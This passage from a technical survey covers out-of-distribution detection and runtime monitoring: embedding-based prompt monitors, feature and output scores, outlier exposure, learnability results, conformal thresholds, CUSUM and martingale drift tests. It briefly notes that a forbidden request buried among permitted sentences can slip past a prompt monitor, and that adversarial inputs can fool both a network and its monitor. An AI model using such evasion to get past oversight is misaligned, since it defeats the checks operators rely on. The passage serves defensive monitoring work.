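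A company that hasn't trained a copy can compare the embedding of each prompt with those of permitted requests. Results on text embeddings suggest caution. Kim and colleagues fitted their flow to embeddings of documents and measured how well its likelihood separated normal from anomalous ones:

| Documents | AUROC |
|---|---|
| News articles (AG News) | 0.759 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.655 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.619 |
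| IMDb film reviews | 0.501 |

The flow was the best of seven methods on the first three collections, but on film reviews it was no better than guessing. The collections contain documents rather than prompts. They come from a 2022 benchmark, so newer embeddings might do better. Even at 0.759, the flow scores a randomly chosen anomalous article as more normal than a randomly chosen normal one about a quarter of the time.

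A monitor that embeds a long prompt as a whole can also miss a forbidden request within it. If 19 sentences concern boilers and one asks for medical advice, the prompt's embedding may remain close to those of permitted requests. Scoring each sentence separately makes the medical question easier to detect, but it gives the monitor 20 chances to raise a false alarm, for example by rejecting a harmless greeting because it has nothing to do with boilers.

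## Which unfamiliar inputs the scores cannot catch

None of the scores so far directly measures whether an input came from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores based on a classifier therefore have failures that refining them cannot fix. A feature score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. An output score measures how unsure the network is about which familiar class to choose. An unfamiliar input can have features close to those of the training data and one clearly leading class, in which case neither kind of score detects it.

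### Features the network never learned

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the features it computed overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Fur is enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, so training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

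Which inputs the scores miss depends on the cues the network uses. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that a classifier relying on texture, colour or background can be confident about an unrelated object that shares those cues with a familiar class. An image that people would call far OOD can then be as hard to detect as a near-OOD one. Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect because, according to *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), they activate the features of particular classes much as familiar inputs do.

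The problem can be worse outside photography. *MOOD* (2026) tests scores on networks that predict the properties of materials. The best score averaged an AUROC of 0.531 over 264 settings. Even supervised probes, which learn from labelled examples, reached only 0.554, so the features probably contain little information about which materials are unfamiliar.

A score can also miss an unfamiliar input whose distinguishing feature the network did learn. Suppose each input has 100 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and an unfamiliar class differs from the familiar one by three standard deviations in a single feature. A distance computed from that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.97. Including the other 99 features, which add only noise, lowers the AUROC to about 0.67.

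Li and colleagues measured this effect on four networks trained on ImageNet. They found the main directions in which the familiar and unfamiliar features vary, and kept the number of directions that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. A developer can't make this selection without the unfamiliar inputs, and the selection does not transfer to other inputs. ImageNet-OOD contains photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. For one transformer, using the best 32 directions for detecting these photographs worsened the detection of textures and iNaturalist images.

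### Confusing ambiguity with unfamiliarity

A photograph of a computer on a desk can fit two ImageNet classes, so a good network should divide its confidence between them even though the photograph is familiar. Li and colleagues found that networks were much less certain about ImageNet images with several correct labels than about other familiar images. Output scores separated these ambiguous images from the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

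The opposite error, accepting an unfamiliar input, is more dangerous. A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks labelled clear photographs of dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet were just as confident about close-ups of striped patterns as about familiar photographs. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, a top-confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones (the FPR@95). The averages for energy, entropy and the largest logit were also above 60%.

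Developers design and train networks to give the same answer when an image is shifted, blurred or noisy. The better they succeed, the harder it is to tell from the output that the image has changed. Attackers can also create inputs that fool both the network and the monitor.

### How much a better score could achieve

Li and colleagues estimated the limit for any score by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones by their features. Unlike any real monitor, the oracle learns from both kinds of image before it is tested on new ones from the same two sources. They treat its remaining error, one minus its AUROC, as irreducible.

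The largest of the twelve networks tested, ViT-G/14, was trained on 142 million images. The oracle's error was still above 5% when it used this network's features to separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. The best of six ordinary scores did worse than the oracle on every network.

"Irreducible" is too strong for this error, because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, and another network might have more useful features. However, the oracle may also make detection look easier than it is, because an oracle trained on one collection of unfamiliar images may recognise them by their typical backgrounds or image quality rather than by their unfamiliar content.

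Lee and Kang (2026) tested this in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* by fitting a linear detector to the features in two ways. In one test, they trained the detector on some images from an OOD collection and tested it on others from the same collection. In the other, they trained it on several collections and tested it on one left out of training. The table gives the average AUROC, along with the result of a fixed score that uses no OOD data.

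| Familiar data | Same collection | New collection | Fixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on a new OOD collection than the score that needed no OOD data. A realistic monitor therefore can't be expected to improve on ordinary scores as much as Li and colleagues' oracle does. This supports their broader point, since examples of one kind of unfamiliar input may help little in detecting another.

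*Decodable but Not Detectable* finds a similar gap when a detector uses the network's response to small internal disturbances. In 19 settings, a classifier trained with the right labels had an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data closed the gap. The paper also describes mislabelled tests, including one on scanned documents that wrongly counted memos as unfamiliar. The detector's AUROC on that test was 0.326 and rose to 0.911 after retraining without memos. An AUROC well below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the test before concluding that the score failed.

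### Combining scores and using ensembles

Combining a feature score with an output score helps if they miss different inputs. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to the top confidence after putting both on a common scale. The sum improved detection of textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features and logits, was not consistently better than simpler methods. An unfamiliar input with the same features as a familiar one also has the same logits, so both scores miss it.

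Learning the weights of a combined score brings back the problem of recognising collections. Lee and Kang fitted a weighted sum of 13 quantities, most of them derived from an input's distances to the classes. On OOD collections not used for fitting, the weighted sum's AUROC was 1 point higher than their fixed score's on ImageNet and 0.4 points lower on CIFAR-100. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did not cause this problem, so developers can safely tune one constant this way.

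Ensembles have a different weakness. Disagreement between their networks reflects uncertainty about which network is right, and training on more familiar data reduces that uncertainty without making unfamiliar inputs any rarer. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a Bayesian classifier, which keeps a range of plausible weights instead of one set. They trained only its last layer, to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data grew, the range narrowed and the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it did about as well as a single ordinary classifier.

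Adding familiar training data may reduce disagreement on unfamiliar inputs less in ensembles of full networks than in ensembles of single linear layers. Enough familiar data can determine every weight in a linear layer, but deep networks that agree on all familiar inputs can still differ on unfamiliar ones. Developers can check this by measuring whether disagreement on unfamiliar inputs falls as they add training data.

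### Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs

A more direct remedy is to add an "other" class and train the network to assign unfamiliar examples to it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The network then classified bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class therefore works only if the developers can anticipate what kinds of unfamiliar inputs will occur.

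Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, needs no extra class. It trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over the familiar classes whenever it receives an example from a large collection of outliers. If $p_k(x)$ is the confidence in class *k* and *y* is the right class, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

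The first term is lower when the network gives correct answers on familiar inputs. The second is lowest when all *K* classes get the same confidence on an outlier, and α sets its weight. With ten classes, the second term is 2.30 for an outlier if confidence is spread evenly, and 4.15 if one class gets 91% and each of the others gets 1%.

Hendrycks and colleagues reported significantly better detection on images and text. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outliers from other photographs, and it also detected most unfamiliar classes better. It did not improve at detecting handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from the outliers.

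The main drawback was lower accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as blurred or noisy photographs, where the network lost more than 10 percentage points compared with ordinary training. It had learned to give low confidence to many images that differ from the training set, including some it could otherwise have classified. The drop in accuracy might be smaller with other outliers. Two of the three test collections with changed appearance contain ImageNet photographs, as does the outlier collection, so the network may have learned to give low confidence to images from that source.

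An extra class and outlier exposure are more alike than they look. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what an ideally trained network would compute in each case. Let *q* be the probability that an input is familiar and not one of the training outliers. The extra class estimates 1 − *q*. Under outlier exposure, the top confidence becomes

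$$q \times (\text{top confidence if familiar}) + \frac{1-q}{K}$$

Even ideal outlier exposure can confuse ambiguity with unfamiliarity. With ten classes, an image that is certainly familiar but equally likely to be a cat or a dog gets a top confidence of 0.5. An image that is equally likely to be a familiar cat or an outlier gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.55, because an outlier's confidence is spread evenly over the ten classes. The possible outlier therefore looks less suspicious than the familiar image. In practice, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the methods performed similarly when trained in the same way, so the choice of outliers may matter more than the choice between these methods.

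### Why a better density model may not help

A density model of the familiar data does not use the classifier. Earlier experiments showed that such a model can score images of house numbers as more normal than the photographs it was trained on. Li and colleagues use a small example to show that even a perfect density can be the wrong score. In the example, familiar inputs are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs are drawn from a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same standard deviation.

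The model that fits the familiar data best is centred at 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same suspicion score. But an input of 2 is about 7.4 times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while an input of −2 is about 400 times less likely. This model's AUROC is 0.855. Moving its centre far to the left makes it fit the familiar data badly, but raises the AUROC to 0.921 because larger numbers then get higher suspicion scores.

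If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the same shifted model would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the correct density would still give 0.855, so the earlier result is not a reason to use bad density models. The best score is the ratio of the two densities, $p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)/p_{\text{familiar}}(x)$, and the familiar data determines only the denominator.

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the same limitation by noting that ranking inputs by density is equivalent to training an ideal classifier to distinguish familiar inputs from uniform random noise. Such a classifier can succeed without learning much about how a cat differs from a dog, because neither looks like noise.

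A density model can also capture differences that don't matter. In another example from Li and colleagues, the familiar data consists of 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learns the frequency of every breed would rate any dog as far more unusual than any cat, although both are familiar. Modelling only the categories "dog" and "cat" avoids this problem, but requires someone to decide which differences matter.

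### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a method can come with a guarantee. In their setting, an algorithm receives *n* labelled examples of familiar inputs and none of unfamiliar ones. It returns a rule that assigns each new input to a familiar class or rejects it. If a share α of the inputs in operation is unfamiliar, the rule's expected loss is

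$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{familiar}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

Detection is learnable if a single algorithm comes as close as desired to the best available rule as *n* grows, for every α and every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

Overlap between the distributions can make this impossible. Suppose familiar inputs lie evenly between 0 and 10 and unfamiliar ones between 8 and 18, so that a fifth of each group lies between 8 and 10. The best rule accepts this stretch if almost all inputs in operation are familiar and rejects it if almost all are unfamiliar, and in both cases its loss is close to zero. But the training examples, however many there are, contain no information about α, so the algorithm has to return the same rule in both cases. If that rule accepts the stretch, it misses a fifth of the unfamiliar inputs, and if it rejects the stretch,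 it raises a false alarm on a fifth of the familiar ones.

AUROC does not depend on α, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. For example, with the two Gaussians, larger numbers should be more suspicious if the unfamiliar mean is 2, and smaller numbers if it is −2, but the training data is the same in both cases.

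Removing the overlap is not always enough. Suppose one sensor can produce any value between 0 and 10, while another produces only a million evenly spaced values in that range, so that anything between them is unfamiliar. A thousand readings from each sensor would look alike. An algorithm that accepts values in the gaps between its examples would therefore miss unfamiliar values for the second sensor, while one that rejects them would reject normal readings from the first.

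For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and that a large enough network then suffices. Digital images meet this condition, since each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph has 256 possible levels. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of this size, so the guarantee has no practical use without further assumptions.

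More useful guarantees depend on restricting which unfamiliar inputs can occur, such as by requiring a minimum distance τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a general procedure that accepts an input only if no permitted unfamiliar distribution could have produced it. Under the minimum-distance restriction, the procedure accepts inputs within τ of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. If that region has a known maximum size, the number of examples needed also has a fixed limit.

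Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is also learnable when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap and at least one of their densities changes smoothly. The smoothness condition excludes the sensor with a million separate values. They also prove that a lack of overlap is not enough by itself, even if an algorithm may collect as many examples as each case requires. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

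These results explain why detection can work well on far-OOD inputs and still have no general guarantee. They also apply to features. Sharp photographs of dogs and cats are never identical, but their features overlap in the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The overlapping case therefore applies to any score that uses only those features.

### Narrower domains and broader training

A limited operational design domain (ODD) can supply the restrictions the theorems require. A fixed camera above a conveyor belt may receive images of damaged parts, foreign objects or dirt on its lens, but not of a snowstorm or an overturned lorry. Its developers can collect examples of the likely faults and train an "other" class on them. Li and colleagues accept that this can work when the unfamiliar inputs have a common structure, but give autonomous driving as a case where each unfamiliar situation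 may be different.

Even a narrow domain can contain unfamiliar inputs. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) argues that no finite training set can perfectly cover all the pictures a camera could take while approaching a runway, so a network may make unforeseen errors on any new picture. Limits on distance, angle and weather also do not determine what might be standing on the runway.

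Features from broader training help more directly with the case of the dog and the cat. Li and colleagues' main argument concerns networks trained only on the familiar classes, and they agree that pretraining on many more classes generally improves detection. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that DINOv2 features detect unfamiliar images well, but simply fine-tuning the network on the familiar data makes detection worse. Developers who fine-tune such a network for their task can keep an unchanged copy for the monitor, but they then have to run a second network.

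As with EVA02, however, pretraining can include the classes that a test counts as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and saw AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rise sharply for some of the best networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the dataset from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn. Such pretraining is an advantage if similar images occur in operation, but the result does not show how the network would respond to something that was also absent from its pretraining.

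### Whether origin is the right target

Guérin and colleagues would judge monitors by the model scope because an unfamiliar input is harmless if the network handles it correctly. An example from Li and colleagues supports this. They tested a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the 95% threshold, output scores accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. Counting by origin makes every one of these acceptances an error, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of the pairs correctly.

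Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and finding avoidable errors require different scores. The best score for detecting OOD inputs is the density ratio, which does not depend on the network's task. The best score for finding avoidable errors is the regret, which is the network's expected loss on an input minus that of the best possible predictor. They estimated regret using CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. They then ranked 14 methods by how well they identify regret and by how well they detect OOD inputs. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 for near-OOD inputs and 0.04 for far-OOD inputs.

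The agreement varied between tasks, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47 on photographs of faces with estimated ages. Paplhám and colleagues also measured regret on familiar test images, so the low correlations do not show that OOD scores miss the errors caused by unfamiliar inputs. But as with GRAM, good OOD results can be a poor predictor of how well a monitor finds errors on familiar images.

Trying to predict the network's errors instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs does not remove the difficulty. On the materials data, *MOOD* measured how well rejecting the most suspicious inputs avoids large errors. On average, the scores closed only 14% to 37% of the gap between rejecting inputs at random and rejecting the worst predictions first. If a network computes the same features for a dog as for a cat, a monitor that predicts errors from those features will accept the dog if it accepts the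 cat.

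## Setting the alarm threshold and watching inputs over time

An input raises an alarm when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs, as in FPR@95. For example, developers can sort the scores of 1,000 held-out familiar inputs and put the threshold just above the 950th lowest. This makes scoring methods easy to compare, but it fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% regardless of how often faults occur or how much harm a false alarm does.

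Some papers use nearly the same name for a different metric. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) chooses the threshold that catches 95% of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and reports the share of familiar inputs it rejects. Developers can't set a threshold this way without examples of the unfamiliar inputs they expect.

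### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

Suppose a monitor receives 100,000 inputs, of which 1 in 1,000 is faulty. If it catches 90% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 5%, it raises 90 real alarms and 4,995 false ones. Only 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms are real. In general, if π is the share of inputs that are faulty,

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi \times \text{catch rate}}{\pi \times \text{catch rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

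A stricter threshold raises this share but misses more faults. The table shows the trade-off for the same monitor, assuming that scores for familiar and faulty inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Faults caught, out of 100 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 73 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 43 | 30% |
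| 0.01% | 10 | 21 | 68% |

Test sets often hide this problem because they contain a much higher share of faults than real operation does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests monitors for language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. In its pooled test data, 144 of 165 runs were failures, so 97% to 99% of alarms were correct even at false-alarm rates of 5% to 20%. If only 1% of runs failed, about 9% of alarms from a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate would be correct, even if it caught every failure.

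The ranking of two monitors can also depend on how common faults are. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble whose false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the threshold by how many alarms staff can handle. If they can check 150 of the 100,000 inputs, the 0.1% threshold in the table fits, but it misses more than half the faults. In that case, a better score or more staff would help more than moving the threshold.

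For video, the false-alarm rate has to be much lower. At 30 frames per second, a 5% rate means an average of 1.5 false alarms per second, or 5,400 per hour. Averaging one per hour requires a rate of about 0.0009%. The acceptable rate also depends on what the system does after an alarm, since stopping a car is more disruptive than asking a person to look at an image.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns any score into a false-alarm limit with a mathematical guarantee. Developers set aside *n* familiar inputs that they did not use to train the network or the monitor, and compute their scores. For a new input *x* with score *s*(*x*), the *p*-value is

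$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \ge s(x)}{n+1}$$

The monitor flags an input if its *p*-value is at or below the chosen limit. With 999 calibration inputs and a limit of 1%, it flags an input when at most 9 calibration scores equal or exceed that input's score, because (1 + 9)/1,000 = 0.01.

The guarantee requires the new input and the calibration inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new familiar input is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. This holds for any score, however good or bad.

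With *n* calibration inputs, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so 999 inputs cannot support a false-alarm limit below 0.1%. A limit of one false alarm per hour of video at 30 frames per second would require at least 107,999 calibration inputs.

The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a company usually has only one such set and must accept the false-alarm rate it produces. For a limit α and *n* calibration inputs, this rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and *n* + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. With 999 inputs and a 1% limit, about 7% of calibration sets produce a false-alarm rate above 1.5%.

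The relative spread of the false-alarm rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(*n*α), so strict limits need large calibration sets. Novello and colleagues checked the formula with 53 separate sets of 10,000 house-number images and a limit of 10%. The false-alarm rates varied around 10% almost exactly as predicted, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

Developers can guard against an unlucky calibration set by using a stricter cut-off. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for finding a cut-off that keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit with a chosen probability. With 999 calibration inputs, developers can be 90% sure of staying below 1% if the monitor flags an input only when at most 5 calibration scores are at least as high as that input's score. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 0.6%, but the monitor also catches fewer faults.

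When engineers review a log instead of reacting live, they can limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *p*-values of all *m* logged inputs and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *k*α/*m*. It then flags the *k* inputs with the smallest *p*-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal *p*-values, the average share of false alarms is at most α. To flag 100 of 100,000 inputs with α = 10%, the procedure needs 100 *p*-values of 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

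### What the calibration does not guarantee

Conformal calibration does not guarantee that the monitor catches any particular share of faults. If the score were a random number unrelated to the input, the false-alarm rate would still be 1%, but the monitor would catch only 1% of faults.

The limit also applies to the average over all familiar inputs, so it may not hold within one weather type. Suppose 90% of driving is in dry weather and 10% in rain. A false-alarm rate of 0.2% in dry weather and 8.2% in rain averages 1%, but the monitor may be unusable in rain. Developers can calibrate a separate threshold for each weather type if the system can recognise the weather during operation. Each type then needs its own calibration set, with at least 99 inputs for a 1% limit and many more for a stable rate.

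The guarantee also does not apply if the inputs in operation differ from the calibration inputs in ways that affect the score. For example, a threshold calibrated in summer may cause many more false alarms in winter, even if the network handles snow well.

### Why consecutive frames need different treatment

A monitor can wait for three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If each familiar frame had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the chance that three given frames are all flagged would be 0.05³, or 0.0125%. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene. If the frame after a flagged one has an 80% chance of also being flagged, the chance for all three is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2%, which is 256 times as high.

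Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, saw this in a simulated car with an automatic braking system. A speed-limit sign that their model could not reconstruct accurately lowered the *p*-values until the car had passed it. Waiting for more frames would remove such an alarm only if the wait lasted longer than the sign was in view.

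Duration rules should therefore match how long harmless disturbances last. Another of He and colleagues' heading rules for the taxiing aircraft waits about 10 seconds after the error exceeds 10° before raising an alarm, and clears the violation only if the error falls to 8° or less. This way, an error that hovers around 10° doesn't keep resetting the timer.

Developers can also calibrate on whole drives or flights instead of single frames. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) does this because each step depends on all the earlier ones. For example, developers could record the highest score in each of 99 normal drives and flag a new drive once any of its scores exceeds the fifth-highest of those 99. If the drives are exchangeable, at most 5% of normal drives trigger an alarm, however strongly their frames are correlated. But 99 drives take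 much longer to collect than 99 frames.

Combining *p*-values can cause too many false alarms even when the inputs are independent, because all the *p*-values depend on the same calibration set. If that set contains few high scores, every new input looks slightly suspicious. Bates and colleagues calculated the effect on Fisher's test, a standard way to combine *p*-values, for large batches of familiar inputs. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of 20.5%. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate was at least 71.7%.

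### Adding up evidence with a cumulative sum

A thin film of dirt on a lens may raise every score slightly without pushing any single score over the threshold. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, detects such shifts by adding up small amounts of evidence. If *f* is the density of familiar scores and *g* the density expected after the change, the sum is

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(s_t)}{f(s_t)}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

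The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. Scores from familiar inputs tend to lower the sum, but it can't fall below zero, so a long normal period doesn't delay the response to a later fault.

Suppose familiar scores have a mean of 0, faulty ones have a mean of 1, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Each score *s* then adds *s* − 0.5 to the running sum, which resets to 0 whenever it would fall below 0. Scores of 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 1.8, 0.9 and 2.1 give sums of 0, 0, 0.8, 2.1, 2.5 and 4.1. With a threshold of *b* = 4, the sixth score triggers an alarm, though none of the six would be remarkable alone.

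For independent scores, a standard approximation gives the following averages:

| Threshold *b* | Inputs until a false alarm | Inputs until a real shift is detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 |
| 10 | 141,000 | 20 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. To limit false alarms to one per 141,000 inputs, a threshold on single scores would have to be 4.34, and it would take about 2,400 inputs on average to detect the same shift.

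The cumulative sum is less suited to detecting a single odd input. One score of 5 exceeds the single-score threshold of 4.34, but it adds only 4.5 to a sum that has to reach 10 to raise an alarm. A system that must be able to detect both an overturned lorry and a lens that slowly gets dirty therefore needs both tests, and their false alarms add up.

A cumulative sum can also detect a change in spread. In an example from *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the variance of the data rises from 1 to 4 at sample 200 while the mean stays the same, and the test raises an alarm at sample 212.

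### Delays and false alarms in driving experiments

Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 approaches to a stopped car at 20 frames per second. In 92 of them, rain increased beyond the range in the training data. In one of these runs, the network's distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 m and the car crashed. Their detectors combined several *p*-values before raising an alarm. They caught the change in all 92 runs and raised false alarms in 0 to 2 of the 108 normal runs, depending on the settings. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 15 to 26 m.

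These results are good, but the normal runs were short. An example run took 7 seconds, so 108 such runs would total about 13 minutes of driving. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 14 per hour. One version of the detector was also too slow, because generating 20 reconstructions took 75 ms per frame but a new frame arrived every 50 ms. Another version, which measures the distance between an embedding and a fixed centre, took about 2 ms.

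Other researchers apply cumulative sums to the errors of networks that predict where nearby road users will move. These errors are known only after the road users have moved, so the test detects when predictions have become unreliable but cannot reject an input in advance. In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), three variants had average worst-case detection delays of 3, 5 and 8 samples at the same average time between false alarms.

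A single threshold may not suit a whole journey, because prediction errors are normally larger in a busy city centre than on a motorway. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort errors into a low and a high mode and keep a separate sum and threshold for each. In simulations where the modes alternated in a way that resembles real traffic, this cut the detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps and raised the average time to a false alarm from about 1,200 to 2,200 steps. When the mode never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 to 11.8 steps.

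The method also needs an estimate of what errors will look like after the change. The average delay was 8.2 steps when the distribution of these errors was fully known and 12.4 steps when it was unknown. The false-alarm rate was about 3.5% in both cases. By Guo and Su's definition, that is one false alarm every 29 steps, which would be far too many for a car. The researchers also created the changes artificially, by altering the recorded movements to cause large errors.

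### Betting against the assumption that nothing has changed

A cumulative sum will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. A martingale test limits the chance of ever raising one. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the inputs have changed, and it raises an alarm when the money reaches a threshold such as 100. If the inputs have not changed, no bet is profitable on average, so the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that uses this rule.

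One simple bet multiplies the money by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ after each *p*-value. A *p*-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.64 reduces it to 62.5%. Three *p*-values of 0.01 in a row turn 1 unit into 125 and trigger the alarm.

Early versions of the test compared each input with all previous ones, so after a change, the faulty inputs joined the reference set. If 1,000 faulty inputs join 1,000 normal ones, half the set is faulty, and the next faulty input looks ordinary. Keeping the reference set fixed avoids this but makes the *p*-values depend on one another, as they do in Fisher's test.

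Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate this dependence exactly. The *n* reference scores divide the possible values into *n* + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the chance that input number *t* falls in gap *j* is

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of earlier inputs in gap } j}{n+t}$$

With three reference scores, the first input has a 1 in 4 chance of falling in the top gap, above all three. If it does, the second input's chance of falling there rises to 2 in 5, because the gap is probably wider than it seemed. The test uses these corrected chances as the odds for its bets, which keeps the false-alarm limit exact when averaged over reference sets.

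The bet determines which changes the test can detect. A bet that scores will rise or fall misses a change that spreads them equally in both directions. Kuang and Xia therefore split the money between this bet and a bet on their spread, and the combined test detected symmetric changes that an earlier fixed-reference method almost never found. They also prove that with a reference set of fixed size, no test that works for every possible distribution can exceed a certain detection rate, however long it runs.

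A late change causes another problem, because a gambler who bets through a long normal period tends to lose money and has to win it back. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) divides the initial money among many gamblers, one starting at each new input, so the gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The detection delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and the paper proves that no test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm can avoid this.

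They tested the method on a sequence of clean ImageNet photographs followed by heavily corrupted ones, using the spread of a classifier's confidences as the score. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the change, the method detected the change after a median of 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier fixed-reference method. Both kept their false-alarm rate below the 5% limit.

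These photographs were independent of one another, unlike video frames, so 51 images do not translate into 1.7 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. Cai and Koutsoukos found that on correlated frames, a martingale would grow continuously even when nothing was wrong. They restricted the martingale to a short sliding window and chose the threshold by experiment, so the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

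### Responding to drift and recalibrating

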